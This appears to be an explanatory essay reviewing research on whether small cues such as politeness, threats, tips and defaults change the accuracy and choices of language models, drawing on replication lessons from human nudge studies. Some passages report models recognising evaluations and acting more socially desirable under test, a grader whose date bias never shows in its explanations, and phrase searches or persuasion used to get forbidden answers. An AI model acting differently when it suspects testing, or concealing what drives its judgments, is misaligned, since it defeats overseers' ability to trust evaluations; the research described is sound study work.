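| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median effect detectable with 80% power | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
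| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The average nudge in the journals therefore had about six times the effect of the average nudge in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by the low statistical power of the academic studies. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. For instance, academics more often used face-to-face contact, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

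The number of journal papers also dropped sharply just below the usual significance threshold, the pattern that selection models are used to detect. More than four times as many papers had their strongest result just above the threshold (a *t* statistic between 1.96 and 2.96) as just below it (between 0.96 and 1.96). The nudge units' results showed no such drop.

In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos found it too restrictive to assume that the true effects follow a single bell curve, so they also used a selection model without that assumption. This model reduced the journals' average to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. Schimmack is therefore right that the assumed shape matters, but relaxing it did not restore the original average.

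Some of the journal results had other problems. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson found that the three largest effects came from one Swedish supermarket study. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands supposedly raised the organic share of sales from 25% to 76%. But the researchers had compared these sales with the previous week's, not with sales to a randomly assigned control group. DellaVigna and Linos then checked the largest effects and removed the problematic studies, which lowered the journals' average to 6.4 percentage points, still well above the nudge units' 1.4.

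An increase of 1.4 points from the nudge units' average starting level of 17.2% is a d of about 0.04, but it can still be worthwhile. If a city is already sending a million letters, better wording could lead 14,000 more people to do what the city asks, at almost no extra cost. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the nudge units' average effect, the median forecast was 4 points, although the practitioners' median was much closer, at 1.95.

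Nudges may be able to produce larger effects than 1.4 points. Agencies often could not use the design the teams wanted, and they can adopt the best version from each trial instead of the average one. DellaVigna and Linos also left out the only trial that changed a default.

### Defaults, reminders and information

A reminder works only if the person notices it and then acts. Information must also be noticed, and it must change what the person wants to do. A default takes effect when the person does nothing, so it can change the outcome even for people who never think about the choice.

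The averages from Maier and colleagues fit this difference, though loosely. The last two columns show d after correction, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | All estimates | Most precise estimates only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance, including reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |
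| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

The evidence favours an average effect of zero for nudges that provide information or assistance. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the intervals run from no effect to a moderate one. These structural nudges include defaults, but also changes to the range of options or to the effort an option takes. Effort seems to matter. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), interventions that changed effort had an average d of 0.52, compared with about 0.2 for those that worked on attention or memory.

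Szaszi and colleagues see no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, with a few exceptions that include defaults. But the size of a default's effect depends heavily on the setting. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries in which organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers people automatically. That figure includes people who never made a choice, and the countries may differ in other ways. Simonsohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which economists travelling to a conference could pay a fee to offset their carbon emissions. When they had to opt in, 39% paid, and when they had to opt out, 44% did.

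## Which lessons from research on people carry over to language models?

The failed priming studies do not rule out effects of small cues on language models. For old-age words to slow a student's walk, they had to call up a stereotype that then changed how the student moved. In a language model, almost any added word directly, if slightly, shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The important questions are how large the shift is and whether its direction is predictable.

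Most of the lessons that carry over are therefore about method. Some problems that misled psychologists are easier to avoid with models, and others are harder.

### What is easier with a model

Psychologists testing whether a cue changes behavior usually have to compare different people, because they can't make someone forget the cue and repeat the test. If they want to know whether a worksheet about old age changes how fast students walk, they have to allow for some students being faster walkers than others. A language model starts each new conversation afresh unless the software gives it a record of earlier ones, so a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without the cue.

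Asking the same questions in both conditions saves a lot of testing. With different questions in each condition, the earlier "please" example needed about 2,450 questions per condition for 80% power. With the same questions in both, about 390 questions, each asked twice, give the same power if "please" corrects six answers in every hundred and makes two wrong, and the model's answers are otherwise stable.

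Researchers can also run many more trials on language models than on people. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) attempted 192,000 evaluations, far more than any priming laboratory could run. But they used only 20 texts, and they rightly based their confidence intervals on the number of texts, not the number of reruns.

Researchers can also look for the cause of an effect inside the model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traced the influence of a model's earlier answers on its later ones to the model's internal calculations. Disabling part of those calculations (ablation) weakened the influence. But ablation also changed some models' answers to questions asked on their own, and the internal source of the effect differed between models.

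### Models that have read the studies

Psychologists normally exclude participants who have read a paper about the experiment. Language models are trained on thousands of such papers, including the expected results. A model may therefore reproduce a textbook effect whether or not the effect is real in people.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) looked for this problem in a text version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, several actors gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and the real participants went along with them about a third of the time. Bose showed models a transcript in which scripted participants all gave a wrong answer. Some prompts named the Asch experiment, while others described the exercise as a routine group task. Bose also replaced the lines with an invented task about matching strings of symbols, which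 the models were less likely to have seen in training.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% with symbols. The name made almost no difference to two Llama models, which conformed in less than 1% of trials. It's debatable whether naming the experiment is a small cue, since Bose points out that the name of a famous conformity experiment may work as an instruction to conform.

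When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% of trials with the invented symbol task. A researcher who used only lines might have concluded that the model conforms under social pressure. The model was more likely repeating descriptions of Asch's experiment from its training data, although the two tasks were not equally hard for the Llama models.

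A language model doesn't always show an effect described in its training data. The sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, is also common in textbooks, but Bose did not find it in gpt-oss-120B under any condition.

Larger projects have used models as participants in many published experiments. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, ran 154 psychology and management experiments on GPT-4. The model reproduced 317 of 417 significant main effects (76%), meaning its result was significant and in the same direction. It reproduced 39 of 83 interactions (47%), in which one factor changes the effect of another. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a similar rate for main effects in media research (84 of 111, or 76%) but a lower rate for interactions (27%).

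These rates look much less impressive given that GPT-4 also produced a significant effect in 71.6% of cases where the human study had found none. That is almost as often as when the human study had found one. GPT-4's effects were also 1.43 times as large as the human ones on average. Some of the human studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect a real one, but models' answers also vary unusually little, which can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Cui and colleagues left out studies that used priming, so their 76% is not a success rate for priming in models.

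A better test is to give models studies that have already failed to replicate in people. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project. Nine had replicated in people and five had not. The four models reproduced few of the five failed effects, but at most settings they also missed at least half of the sound findings they could be tested on, so the results are weak evidence that models can tell true findings from false ones. Saynova and colleagues also counted a model that gave the same answer every time as showing no effect, so a model could get credit for rejecting a false finding just because its answers never varied.

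Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, got a worse result from a pilot with the same project. For the studies that had failed to replicate in people, their models' results agreed with the human replications 14.3% of the time when the researchers gave each simulated participant a personality and background, and never when they did not. Both samples are small, so it remains unclear how often models reproduce false effects.

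Memory of published papers cannot explain all of the successes. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the human results, and it did well even on studies that were not public when OpenAI trained it. But a model that can predict how people will answer can give that prediction as its own answer, without anything like the process that produces the answer in people. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats answers that match the human pattern as weak evidence that a model shares the human mechanism.

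A model may also keep giving a familiar answer after the question has changed, which is the reverse of reacting to a meaningless cue. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 can work out what someone wrongly believes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it, a change that mattered to the answer.

### Can a model tell that it is in an experiment?

Participants who pick up hints about an experiment's purpose, which psychologists call demand characteristics, may try to give the researcher the expected result. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. Bose's result for gpt-oss-120B suggests that at least one model responds far more to such information than those people did.

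Models can often recognise a test without being told it is one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each conversation came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

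Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, which doesn't show that models behave differently during tests. As evidence that they do, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the activations associated with recognising an evaluation, and safety-related behaviour changed. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) also describes a study in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough questions to infer that they were taking a personality test.

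In studies of cues, an odd phrase or an artificial layout may change a model's behaviour because it makes the prompt look like a test, rather than because of its meaning. A control prompt with no added phrase can't distinguish these explanations. A better control contains an equally odd phrase whose meaning the researcher expects to have no effect. Asking each question in a new conversation also helps, because the model then has fewer clues to the purpose of the study.

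### How a researcher's expectations get in

A researcher's expectations can affect how they write the prompt and score a language model's answers, even though no experimenter is timing the model with a stopwatch, as one timed people in the Brussels walking study.

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) coins the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". A researcher changes the prompt until the model gives the expected result, then reports only the last version. This needn't be dishonest, because prompts often need fixing, for instance when a model misunderstands the answer format. It becomes a problem when the researcher treats the absence of the expected effect as a sign that the prompt is broken.

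Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, showed how much a result can depend on the researcher's choices. She ran 2,430 versions of a test of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the question, the treatment of extreme answers and other details. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so someone looking for either result could have tried versions until it appeared and then stopped.

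Researchers often have a second model grade the answers. If the grader's prompt reveals which answers were produced with the cue, the experiment is no longer blind. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers in 100 pairs. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when a label dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% when the labels were swapped. Its written explanations never mentioned the dates, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

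An earlier grade can have a similar influence. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to grade texts from 0 to 5. In some prompts, they also described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the average grade in seven of the eight models and cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of passing grades by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up test on one model and task, telling the model to disregard the added information did not reduce the drop.

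Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a biased grader can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a cue raises the true share of correct answers from 70% to 72%. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it accepts 90% of correct answers without the cue and only 87% with it, perhaps because the cue changes their style. The measured share then falls from 63% to about 62.6%, so a real gain looks like a slight loss. Testing more questions would reduce random error but not this bias.

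Researchers can introduce this kind of error without noticing. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared models' descriptions of short animations with people's. An early version of the grader's prompt included the average human score for each animation. An audit found that this made the comparison partly circular, so the researchers removed the scores. For questions with a known right answer, a fixed answer key avoids the problem.

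### Does the usual cue work, or does any cue work?

The claim "polite phrases make models more accurate" is about an average, and it implies that someone who picks an ordinary polite phrase should expect a benefit. The claim "some phrase makes this model more accurate" would be true if a single phrase worked, even if thousands of others did nothing.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured both kinds of quantity in a related setting. They used 18 models to label texts for social science research and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. "Risk", which should concern an ordinary researcher, is the share of reasonable combinations of model and prompt that lead to a wrong conclusion. For the best models, it was about 31%, mostly because they missed real effects. "Feasibility" is whether at least one combination gives a particular wrong conclusion,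 which is all a dishonest researcher needs. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination produced a significant result.

Failed replications are strong evidence against the claim that small cues usually work, but weak evidence against the claim that a few do. Suppose researchers pick 50 phrases at random, test each one thoroughly and find that none works. If one phrase in a thousand worked, they would still get this result about 95% of the time. Someone who could test 5,000 phrases would have about a 99% chance of including at least one that works.

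Researchers can hardly test thousands of phrases on people, because each phrase would need its own group of participants. A program can write and test that many on a language model. An attacker who wants a chatbot to break its rules can run such a search, and needs to find only one phrase that works on one model while the company keeps that version in service. The company therefore can't take much comfort from a weak average effect. That average matters much more to a user who has read that politeness helps and wants to know whether to bother.

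Anyone who claims that an effective cue exists has to produce it, whether or not other cues have failed. They also have to show that it works on new questions, because the best of 5,000 phrases will look good on the questions used to find it even if none of the phrases works.

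## Do emotional appeals, tips and threats make language models more accurate?

Ending a question with "This is very important to my career" or offering the model a tip gives it no information about the answer. Such phrases are the closest parallel to the old-age words on Bargh's worksheet, because both are unrelated to the task and people have credited both with large effects.

### Where the 115% came from

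The best-known claim comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They drew on psychological theories of motivation to write 11 phrases, which they added to the end of ordinary prompts, a technique they called EmotionPrompt. Some phrases raised the stakes ("You'd better be sure"), and others offered encouragement ("Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence"). The researchers tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on tasks from two collections: 24 fairly simple ones from Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. Most tasks had 100 questions.

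Li and colleagues reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. Both figures are percentages of the score with the original prompt, and both use only the best-scoring phrase for each model. The table shows where they come from. People wrote some of the original prompts and a program wrote the others, and some tests included five worked examples. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 matches random guessing and 100 matches a human expert.

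| Test | Original prompt | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase | Relative gain, best phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction Induction, human prompts | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7% |
| The same, with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9% |
| Instruction Induction, machine prompts | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7% |
| The same, with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8% |
| BIG-Bench, human prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17% |
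| BIG-Bench, machine prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 213% |

The first four gains average 8%, and the last two average 115%. The 115% depends almost entirely on the bottom row, where the score rose by about five points out of 100. That percentage is so large because the models started barely above guessing. With human-written prompts, the average phrase raised the BIG-Bench score by less than half a point.

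Li and colleagues also wrote that the improvement was consistent across all the models. But on the tests in the table's first row, the phrases on average lowered the scores of three of the six models, including GPT-4, whose score fell from 80.75 to 78.96.

Picking the best of 11 phrases after seeing the scores exaggerates the benefit. The career phrase did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench, where the best phrase was a much longer text that also asked the model for a confidence score and a brief explanation of its reasons. Asking for reasons is an instruction about how to do the task, so any gain from that phrase may have had little to do with emotion.

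On a test of truthfulness, the phrases raised the share of true answers from a model called Vicuna from 77% to 82% on average, but the share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%. A model can avoid false statements by giving answers with almost no content.

### Six techniques in other hands

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff recalculated the BIG-Bench gain for human-written prompts using the average phrase and got about 4%. They then tested EmotionPrompt and four other techniques on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

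They chose 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked every question by hand, because many benchmark questions are ambiguous or wrong. In one of the five, 10.9% of the questions had faulty punctuation. They randomly assigned one of the emotional phrases to each question, so nobody could select the best-performing phrase afterwards. Accuracy rose by 1% overall, with a p-value of 0.74.

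The other techniques did little better:

- Adding "Let's think step by step" made no overall difference. The original study had reported an average improvement of about 36%.
- Giving the model the role of an expert raised accuracy by 1%, which was not significant.
- Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated lowered accuracy by 1% in both cases, also not significantly. An earlier study had suggested that models give worse answers to people who seem uneducated.
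- Repeating the question helped both Llama 3 models significantly, but none of the others.

The published version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), added two older models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a technique in which the model rephrases the question before answering. It again found almost no significant differences.

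These were conceptual replications, with different questions and mostly newer models, so a failure to replicate doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that "Let's think step by step" did help older models and that developers have since trained models to reason step by step without the prompt. That explanation is less convincing for EmotionPrompt, since the average phrase did little in most of the original tests too.

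Vaugrante and colleagues blame the failures partly on poor benchmark questions and on changes in the models. They also criticize researchers who reported only their best prompt, called results significant without reporting a statistical test, or did not say how they graded the answers. Their complaint that EmotionPrompt used only 45 tasks is a little unfair, because most of those tasks had 100 questions.

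Some of the study's tests were small. On 150 questions from one benchmark, emotional phrases raised the smaller Llama 3 model's accuracy by 8.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +21 points, so the phrases might have done nothing for this model or helped it substantially.

### Tips, threats and expert roles

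The Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a report from the Wharton business school. They compared a plain prompt with eight others. Some offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Five models answered each of 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times per prompt.

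Average accuracy hardly changed. Five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant on the science questions, and ten of 40 were on the engineering questions. Chance alone would produce about two in each set, so some of the effects were probably real, but 14 of the 15 involved two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the clearest effects were drops in accuracy. One prompt was written as an email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed, and the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

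Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the largest gain, almost ten points on the engineering questions, when the prompt described it as needing money for its mother's cancer treatment and able to earn a billion dollars. No other model showed a comparable gain.

Accuracy on individual questions changed much more than average accuracy, rising by as much as 36 percentage points on some and falling by as much as 35 on others. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by at least 36 points about 1.5% of the time, or about three times among 198 such questions.

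*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, an earlier report from the same group (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), has stronger evidence. The group asked each of the science questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points between the two wordings, far more than luck could explain. It was more accurate with "please" on some questions and with the order on others, and the differences balanced out across all the questions. But the group ran these tests at temperature 0, which can make a tiny shift inside the model look large, so a 60-point difference doesn't show that "please" had a strong influence there.

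In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six emotions on six benchmarks. Adding the same emotional sentence to every question mostly made a tiny difference, though results varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had hardly more effect than "I am angry". They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. On five benchmarks, it did as well as or better than the average fixed emotion, but the gains were modest.

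This suggests the shifts on single questions are partly predictable. It doesn't show that emotion causes them, because a program that chose among six meaningless phrases might do just as well. The wording of the question seems to matter more. On a set of school maths problems, adding an emotional sentence before the question changed the accuracy of four models by at most 1.8 points, while paraphrasing the question lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

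Offering money has little effect across a wider range of models too. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that 23 models averaged 68.1% accuracy without a financial incentive and 68.6% with one. When the prompt gave the models a human persona, they averaged 68.6% with or without the incentive.

Another popular recommendation, often made by chatbot companies, is to give the model an expert role. A further Wharton study tested such roles on six models with about 500 difficult questions. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that expert roles gave no consistent benefit, even when the expertise matched the question. Telling the models to respond like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six, but this is hardly a subtle cue, since it amounts to requesting worse answers. Models given the wrong expertise for a question sometimes refused to answer, in some cases more than ten times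 in 25 attempts.

### Praise against threats in 28,000 trials

In *Sticks and Stones* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran the most precise test of emotional phrases. They compared the theory that praise makes a model more eager to please and therefore less accurate with the theory that threats impair a model much as stress impairs people. They wrote down four hypotheses before running the experiment.

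Joshi and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five leading models from 2026, using four reasoning benchmarks. Positive phrases were used in 12,000 trials and negative ones in another 12,000, while the remaining 4,000 were neutral. The emotional phrases came in three strengths. The team compared answers to the same questions, which matters because about half of the variation in correctness came from differences between questions.

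Accuracy was 0.04 percentage points higher with positive phrases than with negative ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.42. Earlier research on the two theories had reported effects of two to five points. A true difference of two points would be about ten standard errors from this result, so the data rule out an average difference of that size in either direction. Praise could still have a much smaller effect, such as three more correct answers in every thousand.

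The result for the smaller Llama 3 model was also not significant, but its interval ran from about −3 to +21 points, so it ruled out very little. A reader who knows only that both results were "not significant" can't tell a precise estimate near zero from a study that was too small.

Prompts with either kind of phrase scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower than neutral prompts, which scored 88.9%. The p-value was about 0.02, or about 0.06 after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, which is suggestive evidence of harm. The uncorrected p-value implies an interval from roughly −2.5 to −0.2 points, so a sizeable average benefit is very unlikely even if the harm is not real.

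If emotional phrases do lower accuracy, they may just be distracting. Joshi and colleagues also tried irrelevant text without emotion, and the results fit that explanation. But they added this comparison after seeing their main result, so the explanation needs a new test.

They conclude that the originally claimed improvements of 8% to 115% do not hold. That is correct for these models and benchmarks, but part of their argument is weak. They say the original estimates came from 13 to 20 items, while Li and colleagues' appendix lists 100 items for most tasks. Also, a model that starts at 88.9% accuracy could not improve by 115%. Li and colleagues' table is better evidence against a large effect in the older models.

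### Does rudeness help?

In 2025, news spread that ChatGPT gives better answers to rude people. The source was *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones. A Fortune article, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez), reported the result and the researchers' warning about the small sample.

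A difference of four percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran the test ten times in each tone and found highly significant differences, but they were comparing repeated runs of the same 50 questions, which is the pseudoreplication that Lin warns about. If rudeness had changed two answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a simple statistical test that counts each question once would give a p-value of 0.5.

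Dobariya and Kumar repeated their work a year later in *Mind Your Tone* (2026), using the same 50 questions and then 570 from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, 50 questions | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| 2026, 50 questions | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
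| 2026, 570 questions | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 |

The advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4 on the same questions, and to 0.2 on the larger set. Accuracy also no longer rose steadily from polite to rude prompts. In the second test, Dobariya and Kumar reported a Cohen's d of 1.27 for very rude prompts against neutral ones, although the difference was 2.2 points, or about one question. They divided this difference by the spread between runs, which was small. Dividing by the spread between individual answers would give a d of about 0.06.

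Other researchers did not find a general benefit from rudeness either. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested similar phrases on three models with 1,446 questions. They averaged the ten runs for each question before comparing tones, which avoids the pseudoreplication. Very rude prompts generally did slightly worse, but the difference was significant only in some humanities subjects and mostly disappeared when they combined subjects. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) covers five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and reports that the effect of politeness depends on the model and the language.

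Tone can substantially change the accuracy of some models. In their 2026 study, Dobariya and Kumar added flattery to some prompts and threats to others, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." On the study's 570 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 70.9% with neutral prompts, 60.5% with flattery and 64.2% with threats. GPT-5-nano fell from 82.4% with neutral prompts to 71.2% with threats. But the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with threats, rising from 89.4% to 90.7%.

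The losses of ten or eleven points are much too large for chance, and the Gemini analysis compared answers question by question. These losses are the best evidence here that irrelevant emotional text can substantially change accuracy, though the effect is harmful and its size varies greatly between models. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone might switch a model between modes of reasoning, but they call this speculative. Some of the lost points could also come from refusals or replies to the threat, as happened with Wharton's email.

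### What accuracy leaves out

A phrase that leaves accuracy unchanged may still change the style of an answer. The Wharton researcher Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that personas are "still immensely useful" for this. In the original EmotionPrompt study, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions on quality, truthfulness and responsibility, and answers to emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average. But *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* reports that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable when answers were graded on qualities such as depth and creativity as well as accuracy.

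*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that encouragement raised a small model's rating of its own motivation from 81 to 88 but did not change its performance. Threatening the model, Mistral 7B, with losing money made its answers about 4% longer but no better. A model's description of its own motivation is therefore poor evidence that it will do better work.

Accuracy tests are also weak evidence of whether a model will comply with a request. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a study in which University of Pennsylvania researchers got models to give forbidden answers with persuasion techniques that work on people. A phrase can have this effect without making the model more accurate.

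Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these studies and may respond differently. High scores on easy tests don't prove that tone has no effect on a model. GPT-5-nano scored 99.6% on Dobariya and Kumar's 50 questions with both neutral and very rude prompts, which left almost no room for a difference. On a harder set of 570 questions, very rude prompts lowered its score from 82.4% to 78.0%.

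## Which small cues do change what language models choose?

Offering a model a tip or threatening it rarely changes how many questions it gets right. Defaults, recommendations and examples of other models' work can have much larger effects on what models choose, and these effects are the best evidence for the claim that small cues control models. Most of this evidence comes from studies of agents, which are language models with tools that let them click buttons, write files or buy things for a user.

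### A game of hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested 14 models on a game that other researchers had designed to study nudges in people. The player chooses a basket of prizes from a table with a column for each basket and a row for each kind of prize. The table shows how many points each prize is worth but hides how many of each prize a basket contains. Before choosing, the player can uncover these hidden numbers for a few points each. The score is the total value of the prizes in the chosen basket minus the points spent. Choosing at random earns about 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

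The researchers ran 300 to 340 rounds per model for each kind of nudge and each style of prompt. There were four kinds:

- Default: at the start, the game offered one basket, which the player could accept or decline. It was the basket with the most prizes, ignoring their values.
- Suggestion: the game recommended a random basket and uncovered one promising cell in it for free. This happened either at the start (early) or after the player had chosen a basket (late).
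- Highlight: uncovering cells for one kind of prize cost 1 point instead of 3. The researchers counted this as misleading if another prize was worth more.
- Free information: the game uncovered six cells at the start, and a mathematical model of human choice picked three of them to be as useful as possible.

The table compares people with the models that clearly differed from them. The range for early suggestions comes from *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), a preprint on eight of the models.

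| Behaviour | People | Models that differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the default basket | 88% | 94% to 100% |
| Took the basket suggested early | 35% | 62% to 99% |
| Took the basket suggested late | 25% | 42% to 77%, but 7% and 13% for two models |
| Looked first at a misleadingly highlighted prize | 57% | 83% to 100% |

These effects are large. When the game didn't offer the default basket, people chose it 51% of the time, and most models chose it about as often. The offer therefore shifted people's choices by 37 percentage points and several models' choices by almost 50.

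### Are models really easier to nudge than people?

Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reported the study for the news site PsyPost. The headline fits most of the 14 models but not the strongest ones. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on defaults, suggestions or misleading highlights. (Dolan does mention, further down, that advanced reasoning models behaved more like people.)

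The results for late suggestions don't fit the headline either. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% of them and o3 Mini only 7%, which is lower than the human rate. Cherep and colleagues call this "inversely hypersensitive", because the timing of a suggestion changed the models' behaviour without changing the value of the basket. But by the time a late suggestion arrives, the player has already chosen a basket, often after paying to look inside it, so it is reasonable to accept fewer of them. The human rate is also uncertain. It was 34% in the preprint and 25% in the published paper, which used a different statistical model but took its human data from the same earlier experiment.

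Following the nudge was a very good strategy in the preprint's game, whether or not the models had enough information to predict this. Four models accepted every default and earned about 179.5 points on average, compared with 175 for people. GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 when it had to choose for itself.

The suggestions also contained real information. One example in the preprint told the player that basket 6 had eight A prizes, which were worth 19 points each. Those prizes alone were worth 152 points, compared with 150 for an average basket, and four 11-point B prizes would bring the total to 196. Choosing basket 6 would be reasonable, though a careful player would give up a few points to check the others. The models often used the suggestions poorly. GPT-4o earned 171 points without a suggestion and at most 159 with an early one.

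The misleading highlights also reduced the number of points deducted for looking at a prize. If two prizes are worth 13 and 16 points, losing 1 point to look at the 13-point prize may be better than losing 3 to look at the 16-point prize. Many of the models may have been responding to the smaller deduction.

The experiment's temperature setting could also have exaggerated the difference between models and people. The researchers used a temperature of 0.2 where they could. If a decision depends on a single token, a model that would accept the default 75% of the time at temperature 1 would accept it 99.6% of the time at 0.2. The low setting can't explain why GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model without an adjustable temperature, accepted 99% of defaults. But it makes the other models hard to compare with people, who have no such setting. Rates near 100% also hide differences between models, because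 a model that slightly prefers the default looks the same as one that would accept a terrible basket.

People played a visual game with a mouse, while the models read a text table and called functions. The models also had to accept or decline the default rather than getting it by doing nothing, so it worked more like a recommendation.

### What more reasoning changes

Many recent models can write out reasoning before they act, and users can often choose how much. GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it accepted fewer than people did. It accepted 64% of early suggestions with minimal reasoning, 60% with low reasoning, and a share closer to the human rate with medium reasoning.

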